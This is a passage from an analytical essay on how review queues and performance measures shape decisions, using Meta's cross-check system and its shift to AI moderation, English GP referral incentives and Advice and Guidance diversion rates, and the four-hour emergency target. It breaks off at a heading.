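The reviews were also slow. Meta's goal for the regional stage was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the possible violation was. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Most people see a post when it is new, so a harmful post from a listed account could reach nearly its whole audience before anyone removed it. In a case newspapers reported in 2021, a football star posted a video containing intimate images of another person without that person's consent. People viewed it 56 million times before Meta took it down, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

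The United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users, but 20 percent of the listed accounts and 42 percent of the posts that went through this route. They also brought in the most revenue per user, about three times as much as Europe and 12 times as much as the Asia-Pacific region. The Board took this as a sign that commercial interests shaped the list.

Meta's own criteria support that reading. One factor in deciding who got guaranteed review was how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. Meta tagged accounts as "extremely high severity" if their complaints might reach the chief executive or the chief operating officer. This has some value as a proxy for how hard a question is, because a president's posts do raise hard questions. But a dissident's post can raise the same questions even if nobody calls Meta about it. A dedicated team made sure that every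 eligible government account was on the list, while Meta had no comprehensive way to decide which journalists and human rights defenders should be on it.

### The ranked queue

Everyone else could get a second review only through General Secondary Review, a queue that Meta introduced in 2021 and opened to all users in early 2022. Once a moderator or an automatic system had decided that a post broke a rule, software called the cross-check ranker immediately scored the post on five factors:

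- how sensitive or newsworthy its topic was at the time
- how severe the penalty would be
- how likely it was that the first decision was wrong
- how many people the post would probably reach
- how sensitive the account was, judged largely from the lists

The topic and the account counted most towards a post's score. If the score was high enough, Meta delayed the removal and put the post in a ranked queue for its regional reviewers. These reviewers had to handle posts from listed accounts first and also had duties outside cross-check. They worked on the ranked queue in whatever time remained, and Meta sometimes sent part of it to outside contractors.

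The regional reviewer's decision was usually final. The Early Response Team reviewed posts from this queue only when it had time left after its own work on listed accounts, and then only high-ranking posts that a regional reviewer had already found in violation. Most posts in the queue therefore never reached anyone who could apply the newsworthiness allowance.

A post that got no second review timed out after two to four days in the queue, and Meta then enforced the first decision. The ranker kept adding newer posts, some with higher scores, so a post could fall further behind while it waited.

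The number of reviews thus depended on the ranker's threshold and the reviewers' leftover time. Suppose 1,000 posts a day pass the threshold and reviewers have time for 600, so the other 400 time out. Meta could get the same 600 reviews by raising the threshold until only 600 posts passed, and the other 400 would then come down at once instead of a few days later. The time-out's one advantage is that Meta can count the 400 posts it judged worth a second look but didn't review.

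Reviewers overturned about 80 percent of the first decisions they checked in this queue as of February 2022, and about 70 percent between March and May. If the first decisions on posts that timed out were wrong as often as the ones reviewers checked, at least seven in ten of those removals were mistakes. The true share was probably lower, because the ranker is meant to put likely mistakes near the top. Still, the Board thought it very likely that Meta was removing a significant number of harmless posts in this way.

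Was removal the right default? Let q be the chance that a timed-out post is harmless, r the cost of removing a harmless post and h the cost of leaving a harmful one up. Removing the post has an expected cost of q × r, and leaving it up has an expected cost of (1 − q) × h. Removal is the better default only when

h/r > q/(1 − q).

At q = 0.7 the right-hand side is about 2.3, so removal makes sense if leaving a harmful post up is more than 2.3 times as bad as removing a harmless one. At q = 0.8 the ratio must be more than 4. A suspected scam might well meet that condition, but suspected nudity in a post about breast cancer probably wouldn't.

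The Board made a similar recommendation, that Meta should look at overturn rates for each kind of violation and each language and use them to decide how soon to fall back on the first decision. Meta agreed to analyse the rates but not to base decisions on them, because this could create "an assumption of a violation before the review is conducted". Meta's worry about treating posts from a whole region as suspect is reasonable, but it already assumes a violation whenever a post times out without review.

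### What the overturn rate rewards

Meta told the Board that the overturn rate "is the efficacy rate of the cross-check system" and that it wanted the rate to be high. This is partly reasonable, because if reviewers confirm nearly every removal, they are spending their time on posts that didn't need a second review.

Using the overturn rate as a target favours clear mistakes over hard questions. If a nudity filter flags 100 photographs from breast cancer campaigns, reviewers will restore nearly all of them, and the overturn rate will be close to 100 percent. If the queue instead holds 100 posts like the video of the shooting, on which thoughtful reviewers divide evenly, the rate will be about 50 percent, even though these posts most need a specialist. An engineer who tunes the ranker to raise the overturn rate will therefore replace the videos with photographs. Most reviewers in the queue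 Meta described couldn't apply the newsworthiness allowance, so most of the reversals must have concerned posts that broke no rule on an ordinary reading.

The overturn rate also rises when the first stage gets worse. Suppose reviewers check 100 posts and restore 50. If a badly tuned filter flags another 100 that are plainly harmless, and reviewers restore them all, the overturn rate climbs from 50 to 75 percent. Meta's main public measure of moderation can't correct for this, since it estimates the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. A platform that removes too much will also do well on that measure. The Board suspected that the measure encouraged Meta to automate removals, and saw the high overturn rate in the ranked queue as support for that suspicion.

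The overturn rate also does not measure whether the second decision was right. A regional reviewer who restored every post would produce a rate of 100 percent. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked how the accuracy of cross-check decisions compared with that of its ordinary ones. The rate also covers only reviewed posts, so it does not change with the number of posts Meta wrongly removes without a second review.

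There is no evidence that Meta tuned its ranker this way. The overturn rate on the listed route varied between 30 and 90 percent over a year, yet Meta kept guaranteeing review to the listed accounts. The Board said that Meta might, by its own standard, be checking the wrong content on that route. So Meta seems to have used the overturn rate more to justify cross-check than to decide which posts to review.

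### When quick reviews come first

Review time was not among the five factors Meta listed, though Meta expected to add others. It would be a natural addition when reviewers are short of time. Suppose a ranker estimates how many further views a post would lose if it were wrongly removed, and divides this by the minutes a review takes. The invented figures below assume the penalty is equally severe for both posts.

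| Post | Chance that removal is wrong | Views still to come | Expected views saved by a review | Minutes to review | Views saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer photograph | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Interview with a militant leader | 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 2,500 |

A ranking that ignores review time puts the interview first, but accounting for review time moves the photograph ahead. If there are plenty of posts of both kinds, an hour spent on photographs saves 540,000 views and an hour spent on interviews saves 150,000. Putting the quicker photograph reviews first is therefore reasonable if a view of one post matters about as much as a view of the other, but not if a view of the interview matters more than 3.6 times as much. No ranker can determine from traffic data whether it does.

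Doing quick reviews first is also a good rule when reviewers will eventually get through the whole queue. If three reviews take a minute each and a fourth takes 20 minutes, the four posts wait an average of about seven minutes for a decision when the short reviews go first, and more than 21 minutes when the long one does. The long review finishes only three minutes later if it goes last.

If cases time out, a slow one may never reach the front of the queue, because new quick cases keep arriving ahead of it. The order of the queue then determines which posts get reviewed at all, so a rule meant to shorten waiting times can prevent difficult posts from being reviewed.

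Even without a factor for time, Meta's ranker may have favoured posts that were quick to check. It gave weight to the probability that the first decision was wrong, and obvious mistakes are probably quicker to check than doubtful ones. Its weight on sensitive topics would have had the opposite effect, by favouring posts that people argue about. Nobody outside Meta can tell which effect was stronger.

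### An Urdu news post that nobody checked again

In 2022 the Oversight Board decided case FB-U2HHA647, about a news outlet's Urdu post reporting on the Taliban. Two human reviewers had removed the post for praising a dangerous organisation, although Meta's policy allows news reporting on such praise. Meta told the Board it couldn't explain the error. Its moderators don't have to record their reasons beyond choosing which rule a post has broken.

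The removed post then entered a separate queue, called High Impact False Positive Override, for posts that Meta has already taken down. The scoring is similar to that of the ranked queue described above, with points for the topic, the likelihood of a mistake, the predicted audience and the account. Reviewers get to a post only if they have time.

Nobody gave this post a second review. Meta said this was because of "the capacity allocated to the market" and because the post had a lower priority score than others then in the queue. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on this queue, and they also had other queues to review. Neither of Meta's reasons concerns whether the removal was right. On a quieter day, or with more Urdu reviewers, the same post with the same score might have been restored.

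The outlet's page had once been subject to cross-check, but it was not on the list after Meta reorganised the programme. If it had been, specialists would have had to agree before anyone removed the post. The outlet also risked losing more than the post, because Meta treats every violation of this policy as severe, and accounts with severe violations can lose access to live video and advertising.

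The rule already allowed the post, and a careful reader of Urdu could have restored it. But when reviewers have too little time even for clear mistakes, they are unlikely to get to a post that is less clear-cut and takes longer to judge.

### Forty reviewers and a cartoon

Case FB-JRQ1XP2M involved the opposite error. A Croatian online platform posted a cartoon version of the Pied Piper in which rats flee the city of Knin on tractors. Croatians and Serbs recognised a reference to Operation Storm, the 1995 Croatian offensive during which ethnic Serbs fled the area. Users reported the post 397 times. About 40 human reviewers found that it broke no rule, and none of them referred it to Meta's specialists. Meta decided to remove it only after the Board selected the case.

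Cross-check could not have caught this post, because it applies only to posts that the first review has found in violation. A second review therefore depended on a moderator choosing to refer the post. Meta encouraged moderators to refer "trending content" and to refer when in doubt, but the Oversight Board found that it gave them no clear threshold for when content was trending. Meta's definition combined repetition with potential harm and didn't say how much of either was enough.

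The instruction to refer when in doubt probably didn't help much either. Meta had told these moderators to apply the letter of the policy and ignore intent. Read literally, the cartoon shows rats leaving a town, and a moderator could feel no doubt about it. Asking what the rats and the tractors stood for would have raised doubt, but moderators had been told to ignore that question. A trigger based on their uncertainty would have failed for the same reason.

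Automation made the problem worse. After a certain number of decisions that a post broke no rule, Meta's system answered further reports automatically, without another review. For most posts this saves time and does no harm. But the moderators agreed because they were all following the same instruction, and the system treated their agreement as settling the question even while hundreds of users were reporting that they disagreed.

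Meta has another system, Dynamic Multi Review, which sends some posts to several reviewers and takes the majority's decision. If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time. If all three make the same error because of the same instruction, a majority is no better than one reviewer. A vote on the Knin cartoon would have gone about 40 to none in favour of what Meta later accepted was the wrong answer.

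Meta would have caught the cartoon if it had referred every post that drew a few hundred reports. But groups of users sometimes report harmless posts together to get them removed, and if Meta published the number, they would know how many reports to send. Disagreement between users and reviewers seems a better signal than the number of reports alone, though organised groups could fake that too.

After Meta removed the post, it and the Board still disagreed about why the post broke the rules. Unlike Meta, the Board thought the cartoon contained a veiled threat of violence, because the tractors referred to a real expulsion. The Board called the failure to refer the post "a systemic breakdown". It wanted Meta to study whether moderators needed more ways to refer posts, and whether the automatic replies were keeping some posts from reaching specialists.

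### Separate queues and enough reviewers

Most of the Board's recommendations on cross-check addressed the competition for reviewers' time. It recommended that Meta use separate queues or different priorities for accounts it lists for human rights reasons and those it lists for business reasons. It also wanted Meta to stop making the ranked queue depend on leftover time, and to consider reserving some of the Early Response Team's hours for it. Reserved hours would let the team review difficult posts by ordinary users before finishing the listed posts, which a better score cannot do.

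Meta only partly accepted most of this. It agreed to separate the two kinds of account where it could, but argued that the distinction would sometimes be unclear because giving people a voice serves both its business and its human rights responsibilities. Instead of promising reserved hours, Meta offered to explore letting more reviewers apply the context rules if they first showed they could make good, consistent decisions. It also agreed to use reviewers who speak the relevant language wherever possible.

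The Board also wanted Meta to hire enough reviewers for everything its systems selected, and not to shorten the queue "by artificially raising the ranker threshold or having its algorithm select less content". Meta agreed to this in full. The same condition would have ruled out what U.S. Bank did with its alerts.

Meta could also shorten the queue while keeping the threshold where it is, by letting more posts time out before anyone reviews them. In the same reply, it described time-outs as a key way of avoiding a backlog in the ranked queue, and said it would explore using them on the listed route when volumes surged. The Board had proposed to judge Meta's progress by whether the backlog shrank from quarter to quarter, but a shorter time-out would shrink it without any extra reviews. The number of posts that time out would be a better measure. So would the share of selected posts that a person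 reviews, as long as Meta didn't change the threshold.

The Board's demand has its own difficulty, because the number of posts Meta's systems select for review depends on the threshold. The Board argued that more posts would benefit from review because the overturn rate was high. That argument is convincing at 70 or 80 percent, but, as with the bank's alerts, further reviews eventually stop being worth the time. According to a progress report from Meta, the Board later asked the company to explain how it sets its thresholds for human review, in an opinion on Meta's treatment of the word "shaheed".

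### The move to AI enforcement

In 2025 Meta changed what enters these queues by concentrating its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, to make fewer mistakes. Fewer doubtful removals at the first stage should mean fewer posts waiting for a second review. They would also tend to lower the overturn rate, which would count as a decline on Meta's old measure.

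In March of that year, the cross-check teams also asked the Board how to cover more users. Meta says this led it to invest more in Dynamic Multi Review, while specialists kept reviewing the most sensitive posts, such as those about activism and journalism. Majority votes should reduce careless errors like the one that probably took down the Urdu post, but they would not help with the Knin cartoon.

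A larger change began in March 2026, when Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement in the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods. In early tests, these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta also planned to rely less on outside contractors, whose staff had handled part of the ranked queue. *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) named Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators.

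By June, the Financial Times had reported that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90 percent of the review work for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), citing Axios in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) described the plan as rerouting requests for human review to language models.

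The goal of having AI do more than 90 percent of the review work for those types of content leaves less than 10 percent for people. It therefore works as a cap on referrals, which could keep hard posts from human reviewers when a war or disputed election produces more of them. The plan may also do a lot of good. A language model can review posts in Urdu even when Urdu-speaking reviewers are scarce, and Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. If a model reliably gave every removal a second review, far fewer clear mistakes would time out, and the remaining human reviewers could spend their time on posts that need judgment.

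That depends on the trigger, and Meta has published little about it. It has promised that people will make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", and its examples are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Both have serious consequences, but many such cases have clear answers. A post that raises a hard question about newsworthiness may involve neither a disabled account nor the police.

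The Board has had early, confidential access to the new system. When Meta announced it, the Board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals. But it warned that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and questioned whether the system could protect human rights in a crisis. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published in October, invites public comments to inform guidance for the whole industry, including on how these systems should route posts and when they should refer them to people.

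## Paying English family doctors to refer less or to ask first

Patients in England usually need a referral from a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, before seeing a hospital specialist on the National Health Service (NHS). About one GP consultation in 20 leads to a referral. GPs made roughly 13.6 million referrals in 2015–16, over 18 percent more than five years earlier, according to *Improving the management of musculoskeletal conditions*.

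NHS bodies want fewer referrals because hospital care is expensive and unnecessary appointments keep other patients waiting. GPs also refer at very different rates, for reasons nobody has fully explained, so some probably refer too often and others too rarely. Winpenny, Miani and colleagues point out in *Improving the effectiveness and efficiency of outpatient services* (2016) that over-referral costs money and may harm patients, while under-referral deprives them of treatment that could help.

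Some reports class 30 to 40 percent of referrals as inappropriate or avoidable, but nobody has a reliable definition of an appropriate one. Judging a referral by the eventual diagnosis can mislead. English guidance in effect asks GPs to refer anyone with at least a 3 percent risk of cancer. Of 100 patients exactly at that threshold, about 97 turn out not to have cancer, but the GP was right to refer them all. Under the cost-based rule, a 3 percent threshold treats a missed cancer as about 33 times as bad as a needless referral. If a payment led GPs to wait for a 5 percent risk instead, about 40 of every 1,000 patients with risks spread evenly between 3 and 5 percent would have cancer and not be referred.

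### Payments for referring less

From 1991 to 1999, practices could volunteer for fundholding, a scheme that gave them a budget for certain kinds of planned surgery and let them keep any surplus. *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and Jacobs, 2005) used the end of the scheme as a natural experiment. Using data on over 7,000 practices, it estimated that removing the incentive raised former fundholders' admissions for this surgery by 3.5 to 5.1 percent, as quoted by Healthcare Economist (2006). An earlier version, *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour*, put the effect at 3.3 percent. This was 57 percent of the gap between fundholders and other practices, so comparing the two groups directly would have made the incentive look nearly twice as strong as it was.

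In the early years of fundholding, a practice's budget depended on its activity in the year before it joined the scheme. Croxson, Propper and Perkins (2001), in *Do doctors respond to financial incentives?*, argue that GPs could therefore gain by raising referrals in that year and lowering them afterwards. Any scheme that pays for a reduction from a baseline has this weakness if doctors know the baseline year in advance.

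In 2015 Pulse, a magazine for GPs, found that at least nine clinical commissioning groups (CCGs), the local NHS bodies that then planned health services, were offering practices money for meeting referral targets. The first three schemes in the table come from Pulse's *GP practices offered payments to cut urgent cancer referrals* and the BBC's *GPs being paid to cut patient referrals*. Pulse reported the Rotherham scheme later.

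| CCG | What a practice had to do | Payment | Did cancer referrals count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East Lincolnshire | Cut referrals to the level of the lowest-referring quarter of practices | Over £6,000 for an average practice | Yes |
| Birmingham South Central | Cut outpatient visits, emergency visits and emergency admissions by 1% | Over £11,000 for an average practice | No |
| Lambeth | Move towards the average local referral rate | A small part of a wider payment | Yes; the CCG said it could not separate them |
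| Rotherham | Cut outpatient appointments by 1%, or to the average of nearby practices | Part of a scheme worth £3.36 per patient | Yes |

Some offers were larger. *GPs offered up to 50% cut of savings*, a later Pulse investigation, found that a quarter of the 181 CCGs that replied had some financial incentive to cut referrals. One paid practices £5 per patient for cutting referrals by at least 10 percent. A practice with 8,000 patients and 2,000 referrals a year would get £40,000 for making 200 fewer, or £200 for each referral avoided. Coastal West Sussex offered groups of practices half the savings from reduced hospital activity. Its clinical lead said the money went on local services, no GP received any of it, and the aim was to stop patients waiting months for a specialist who would only send them back.

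Some CCGs included urgent cancer referrals in the total to be reduced, while national advisers wanted GPs to nearly double the number of patients they sent for cancer tests. Suppose that 200 of the practice's 2,000 referrals are for suspected cancer. If it doubles those to 400 and still cuts its total by 10 percent, it has to cut its other referrals from 1,800 to 1,400, or by 22 percent. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, told the BBC it wanted "to increase not deter" appropriate referrals for cancer checks.

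### Were necessary referrals lost?

The doctors' leaders and the cancer charity who criticised these payments warned of what might happen. Neither Pulse nor the BBC described a patient whose cancer went undiagnosed because a practice wanted the money. According to a local GP leader, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, said the payment in a Bolton scheme could count as an inducement if someone challenged it and it had changed GPs' behaviour.

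The fundholding studies show that money can change how many patients go to hospital, but they don't show which patients stop going. Akbari, Mayhew and colleagues (2008) found the same gap when they reviewed 17 studies in *Interventions to improve outpatient referrals from primary care to secondary care*. All but one of the studies that tested financial or organisational changes reported only the number of referrals. The reviewers concluded that financial changes can alter that number, but that nobody knew whether the changes made referrals more appropriate.

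Schemes that checked referrals without paying GPs to make fewer also seem to have had little effect. *Do referral-management schemes reduce hospital outpatient attendances?* (Cox, Steel and colleagues, 2013) studied 85 practices in Norfolk with 714,000 registered patients. The practices belonged to five groups. Three used a referral-management centre, which handles referrals on their way to hospital, and in the other two, GPs reviewed one another's referrals. The researchers followed 376,000 outpatient attendances over three years, adjusted for patients' ages, and looked for a change after each scheme began.

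Attendance did not fall in any group. In one group with a management centre, it rose by 1.05 visits per 1,000 people a month. The centres had an average annual budget of £5.18 per patient, compared with £0.97 for review by colleagues.

The study also compared each group with the national rate, but that comparison could hide an effect common to many schemes, because 91 percent of the local bodies then responsible for such services were managing referrals in some way. The researchers also could not measure whether referrals had become more appropriate. If a scheme stopped 50 needless referrals and prompted 50 necessary ones, attendance would stay the same even though patients were better off.

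Appropriateness is easier to measure when a test can settle it. In one trial that Akbari and colleagues reviewed, a GP's referral of a child with fluid in the middle ear counted as appropriate if the specialist found hearing loss above a set level. The share of appropriate referrals rose from 23 to 52 percent among GPs who had a checklist and a training video, and fell in every other group. But like Meta's overturn rate, this measure leaves out cases that nobody referred, so a GP could score 100 percent by referring only the child with the most obvious hearing loss.

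Winpenny and colleagues reviewed 183 later studies and found that guidelines and training could raise referrals as well as lower them. They therefore advised health services to aim for appropriate referrals instead of lower demand. Bolton Saghdaoui, Lampridou and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to improve referrals from primary care to outpatient specialist services*, found no single approach that worked everywhere, though combinations of measures in practices and hospitals seemed to do better. They excluded cancer referrals, which had caused most of the alarm in 2015.

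### Asking a specialist first

Winpenny and colleagues thought letting GPs ask specialists for advice by email or phone was promising. In one study, specialists resolved 88 percent of such consultations without a hospital visit, and inappropriate referrals fell from 25 to 10 percent. The NHS version, Advice and Guidance, began in 2015. A GP sends a question about a patient, usually through the NHS's electronic referral system, and a specialist replies with advice or, if the GP has authorised it, turns the question into a referral. If the specialist sends only advice, the GP keeps treating the patient.

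In April 2025 NHS England began paying practices £20 for each request for advice made before a referral. Its *Enhanced Service Specification* described the service as intended for patients whose need for a referral was uncertain. It allowed one claim per episode of care, let local bodies cap each practice's claims, and provided for audits of unexplained increases. The national budget of £80 million was exactly enough for four million requests, the most the government hoped for in 2025/26. The government hoped that two million of them would be "diverted", meaning that the patient would not join a hospital waiting list.

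The fee was the same whether or not the patient ended up in hospital, so a practice gained nothing by withholding a referral. This was an improvement on the 2015 schemes, but a practice still earned as much for an easy question as for a hard one. Hospitals also had an incentive to divert requests, because from 2022 they could count diverted requests towards the activity target that qualified them for extra payments (Rolewicz, Bagri and Scobie, 2026, *Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care*).

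By the end of December 2025, GPs had made around 2.6 million requests, and hospitals had diverted 1.1 million, according to Pulse's *GP A&G requests set to fall short of budget allocated for scheme*. To reach four million, GPs would have had to make about 467,000 requests a month from January to March. They made 342,005 in March, according to *Electronic patient record systems* (2026), an interim report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to NHS patients in England. Some areas under-reported that month.

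Requests for advice rose by nearly a quarter between the start of the payment and October 2025, but they were already growing, and Rolewicz and colleagues saw no sign that the payment had sped up the growth. Hospitals may have caused some of the increase. In Pulse's *GP advice and guidance requests up nearly a quarter since payment introduced*, Paul Evans, a GP leader in north-east England, said that some departments in Newcastle had decided to accept only advice requests, so practices that would once have sent a referral were sending a question instead.

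The government ended the £20 fee in April 2026 and moved £82 million into practices' core funding, so practices no longer earn anything by asking an extra question. The new contract requires GPs to use Advice and Guidance before or in place of a planned referral "where clinically appropriate".

### What a diversion counts

A request counts as diverted when the specialist returns it to the GP with advice that is expected to have prevented a referral. But nobody can observe whether the GP would otherwise have referred the patient. The GP may only have wanted to check a dose.

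Suppose GPs send a hospital 100 requests. The specialists return 10 with advice and give the other 90 patients appointments, so the diversion rate is 10 percent. The GPs then also send 20 easy questions they used to handle alone, such as whether a slightly low vitamin D result matters, and the specialists return all 20 with advice. The diversion rate rises to 25 percent (30 of 120 requests), but the hospital still sees the same 90 patients.

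Other changes would give the same rate:

| | Requests | Returned with advice | Diversion rate | Patients given appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| GPs add 20 easy questions | 120 | 30 | 25% | 90 |
| Advice replaces 15 needless visits | 100 | 25 | 25% | 75 |
| Specialists turn away 15 patients who need to be seen | 100 | 25 | 25% | 75 |

Counting appointments exposes the easy questions. But the count is 75 whether the advice is good or the hospital is turning away patients it should see, and only following up the patients would show which is happening.

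In general, if a hospital diverts d requests out of n, the number of easy questions needed to reach a rate r is

x = (rn − d)/(1 − r).

With n = 100, d = 10 and r = 0.25, x is 15/0.75, or 20. HSSIB heard that each reply typically takes about ten minutes, so those 20 questions would take specialists more than three hours.

GPs immediately saw that asking easy questions could raise the diverted share. When Pulse reported a 25 percent diversion goal in March 2026, one GP joked in the comments about referring every slightly low vitamin D result to rheumatology to help colleagues reach their targets. There is little sign that many easy questions had entered the system by then. They should have raised the diverted share, but Rolewicz and colleagues found that it fell from an average of 51 percent before April 2025 to 49 percent in the following eight months. This is weak evidence, because hospitals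 had forced some referrals into the advice system, which would have lowered the share and could have masked an increase in easy questions.

Ministers nevertheless treated each diversion as an avoided referral. Stephen Kinnock, a health minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that GPs had dealt with 1.3 million referrals that would otherwise have ended up in hospital care. The following month he said that 1.1 million patients had been kept off waiting lists between April and November 2025. That figure was the number of diversions.

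National referral totals can't show how many of these diversions replaced a referral. Between April and November 2025, diversions were 18 percent higher than a year earlier, an increase of roughly 160,000, and referrals were 3 percent higher. GPs made about 14 million referrals in those eight months, assuming the average of around 400,000 a week that HSSIB gives for October 2025. Even if every extra diversion had replaced a referral, referrals would have risen by about 4 percent without them instead of 3, and ordinary growth in demand could easily hide a difference that small.

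If specialists divert 49 percent of requests and a share s of those diversions really replace a referral, the fee for each avoided referral is £20/(0.49 × s). That is about £41 if every diversion replaces one and about £163 if only a quarter do, not counting the specialists' time.

A trial that Akbari and colleagues describe shows how researchers could find out how many referrals are really avoided. GPs who wanted to refer a patient first had to send the patient to another doctor in the same practice. The second doctor thought 109 of the 173 patients with complete records needed an immediate referral. A count taken that day would have shown 64 avoided referrals, but within a year 13 of those 64 patients had gone to the specialty the first doctor had in mind and 17 to a different one, leaving 34 with no referral. The NHS could ask GPs to record, before they send a question, whether they would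 otherwise refer the patient, and then check hospital records a year later. GPs could give false answers, but they would have little reason to now that the fee has gone.

### Is 25 percent a target?

In a March 2026 framework for local health services, the government wrote, "We aim to contribute to a diversion rate of at least 25%". The aim applied to at least ten busy specialties, with a deadline of March 2027. Pulse's *Government sets target for one in four GP referrals to be 'diverted'* reported it as a target, and the Daily Telegraph accused the NHS of rationing referrals.

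The health secretary, Wes Streeting, replied that there was "no 1-in-4 target for GPs", in a letter published in the Department of Health and Social Care's *How Advice and Guidance is helping to cut waiting times for patients* (2026). Kinnock (2026) wrote in *General Practitioners*, a written answer that April, that "there is no target for A&G." He said the 25 percent figure came from areas where the model was already working well and showed the potential benefit elsewhere.

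Streeting's statement can be literally true, because the framework did not give individual GPs a quota. Kinnock's is harder to accept, because "at least 25%" by a set date is a goal for a rate, whatever the department calls it. The department had similarly told Rolewicz and colleagues that the four million requests and two million diversions were "ambitions". A hospital manager who reads "at least 25%" in a national framework may not distinguish an ambition from a target.

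It is also unclear what the 25 percent is a share of. If it were a share of advice requests alone, the target would have been well below what hospitals were already doing, since NHS England gave the national average diversion rate as 45 percent in 2025/26. It is presumably a share of all requests and referrals together, which is how Pulse read it. On that reading, GPs' easy questions would still raise the rate.

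### One queue for questions and referrals

Advice requests and referrals increasingly arrive through the same channel. In its guidance, NHS England told hospitals to set up a single point of access by the start of October 2026, beginning with ten specialties, to receive all advice requests and planned referrals electronically, except urgent ones for suspected cancer. A specialist team reviews each case and can offer an appointment, order tests, send the patient to another service or reply with advice. A GP who asks for an appointment may therefore get advice instead, which in practice makes the specialist a second gatekeeper.

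There is a good case for this arrangement. A specialist may spot that a patient needs a different clinic or could have a test before the appointment. Most advice requests get a first response within two working days, and patients on long waiting lists can also come to harm. Clinicians told HSSIB that most exchanges had helped patients, and many GPs valued fast answers they could learn from.

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, accepts the use of advice, but its *GPCE updated guidance on Advice and Guidance (A&G)* (2026) says that GPs must keep the right to refer and that hospitals must not use advice to turn patients away or pass unfunded work to practices. A hospital's reply may ask the GP to order tests, monitor a condition or start an unfamiliar drug, and the patient is still in the GP's care if something goes wrong. If a hospital answers a referral with advice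 that doesn't solve the problem, the BMA advises practices to write back and keep a copy in the patient's record.

NHS England agrees that a GP who is still concerned after receiving advice should have a way to refer, if the referral is "clinically appropriate". HSSIB found no national definition of that phrase, and GPs and specialists disagreed about which patients it covered. Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether a mole is dangerous, which a biopsy can settle. Others are about what an appointment is for. Several specialists thought the decision was theirs, while others recognised that some patients need what they called a "therapeutic consultation". Someone who has had pain for years may want a specialist to examine them and explain that there is nothing left to try. Because the visit may change no treatment, a hospital and a GP could reasonably disagree about whether it was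 necessary.

### What the safety investigators found

HSSIB gathered evidence between April and July 2026 and found that Advice and Guidance had contributed to near misses and to physical and psychological harm, because of how the NHS had implemented it, fitted it into other processes or monitored it. The harm came from delayed or missed diagnoses and delayed care and treatment. HSSIB could not determine the extent of the risk, partly because safety data were limited.

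It searched the national incident-reporting service for 2023 to 2025 and found 63 reports that mentioned the scheme. In 25 of them, the scheme may have contributed to actual or potential physical harm. Of these, one was recorded as severe harm, two as moderate harm, four as low harm and 15 as no harm, and three had no level recorded. GPs made over 8.5 million requests in the same period, but dividing 25 by that number would badly understate the risk because practices report few incidents. Most of the examples of physical harm came from clinicians who spoke to the investigators, and many of those cases were not in the national records.

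Most of the 25 reports concerned late or missing replies. In one case examined by a coroner, a GP asked neurologists for advice about a man with epilepsy who was having repeated seizures. After a month without an answer, the GP sent an urgent referral. It went unanswered for more than six weeks, and the man died after another seizure. Nobody had diverted this patient, but the coroner noted both delays among several factors.

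In another case, closer to what critics of diversion fear, a GP suspected that a patient had skin cancer and sent several referrals, which reportedly had to go through an advice pathway. Each time, the hospital replied with advice based on a photograph. When a specialist finally saw the patient, more than six months later, the diagnosis was melanoma, more advanced than when the GP first suspected it. If the hospital logged each reply as a diversion, its figures improved several times because of this one patient. National guidance says hospitals should not use advice in place of an urgent referral for suspected cancer.

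HSSIB did not link either case to a diversion target, and its search of incident reports ended before the 25 percent figure appeared. It did hear that some areas had introduced "rejection targets" when they set up the system. National officials said providers had misinterpreted national expectations, but accepted that the wording of national documents had contributed.

In 2025/26 NHS England expected local health boards to carry out an audit wherever the diversion rate exceeded the national average of 45 percent, which could have caught excessive diversion. But HSSIB found that the national dashboard could not show which referrals had been diverted, so the boards would have had to count them by hand. HSSIB saw no board doing so, though NHS England later gave it one example and said it planned to make the data available. HSSIB recommended a rapid evaluation of the risks, and said that acting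 on the findings before any further expansion would ensure that the NHS had identified and managed those risks.

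## Hospital admission decisions under time targets and full wards

Emergency department doctors, like GPs, have to decide whether a patient can go home or needs a specialist. In England they make this decision under a time target. The government announced a four-hour limit in 2000, and from December 2004 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In November 2010 the required share fell to 95 percent.

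This target limits time rather than the number of referrals, but it can still change who gets referred, because admitting a patient to a ward stops the clock. Suppose a man comes in with chest pain, and the blood test that would probably clear him won't be back until four and a half hours after he arrives. The doctor would normally wait for the result, but the target makes her decide before she has it. Sending him home is the more dangerous guess, so she admits him. The target has lowered her threshold for admission.

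Hospitals had strong reasons to meet the limit, as Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) describe in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95 percent target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient kept over four hours, while it earned about $140 for treating the average patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Computer systems alerted staff as patients neared the limit, and most departments employed someone to track how long patients had been there.

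### The spike at four hours

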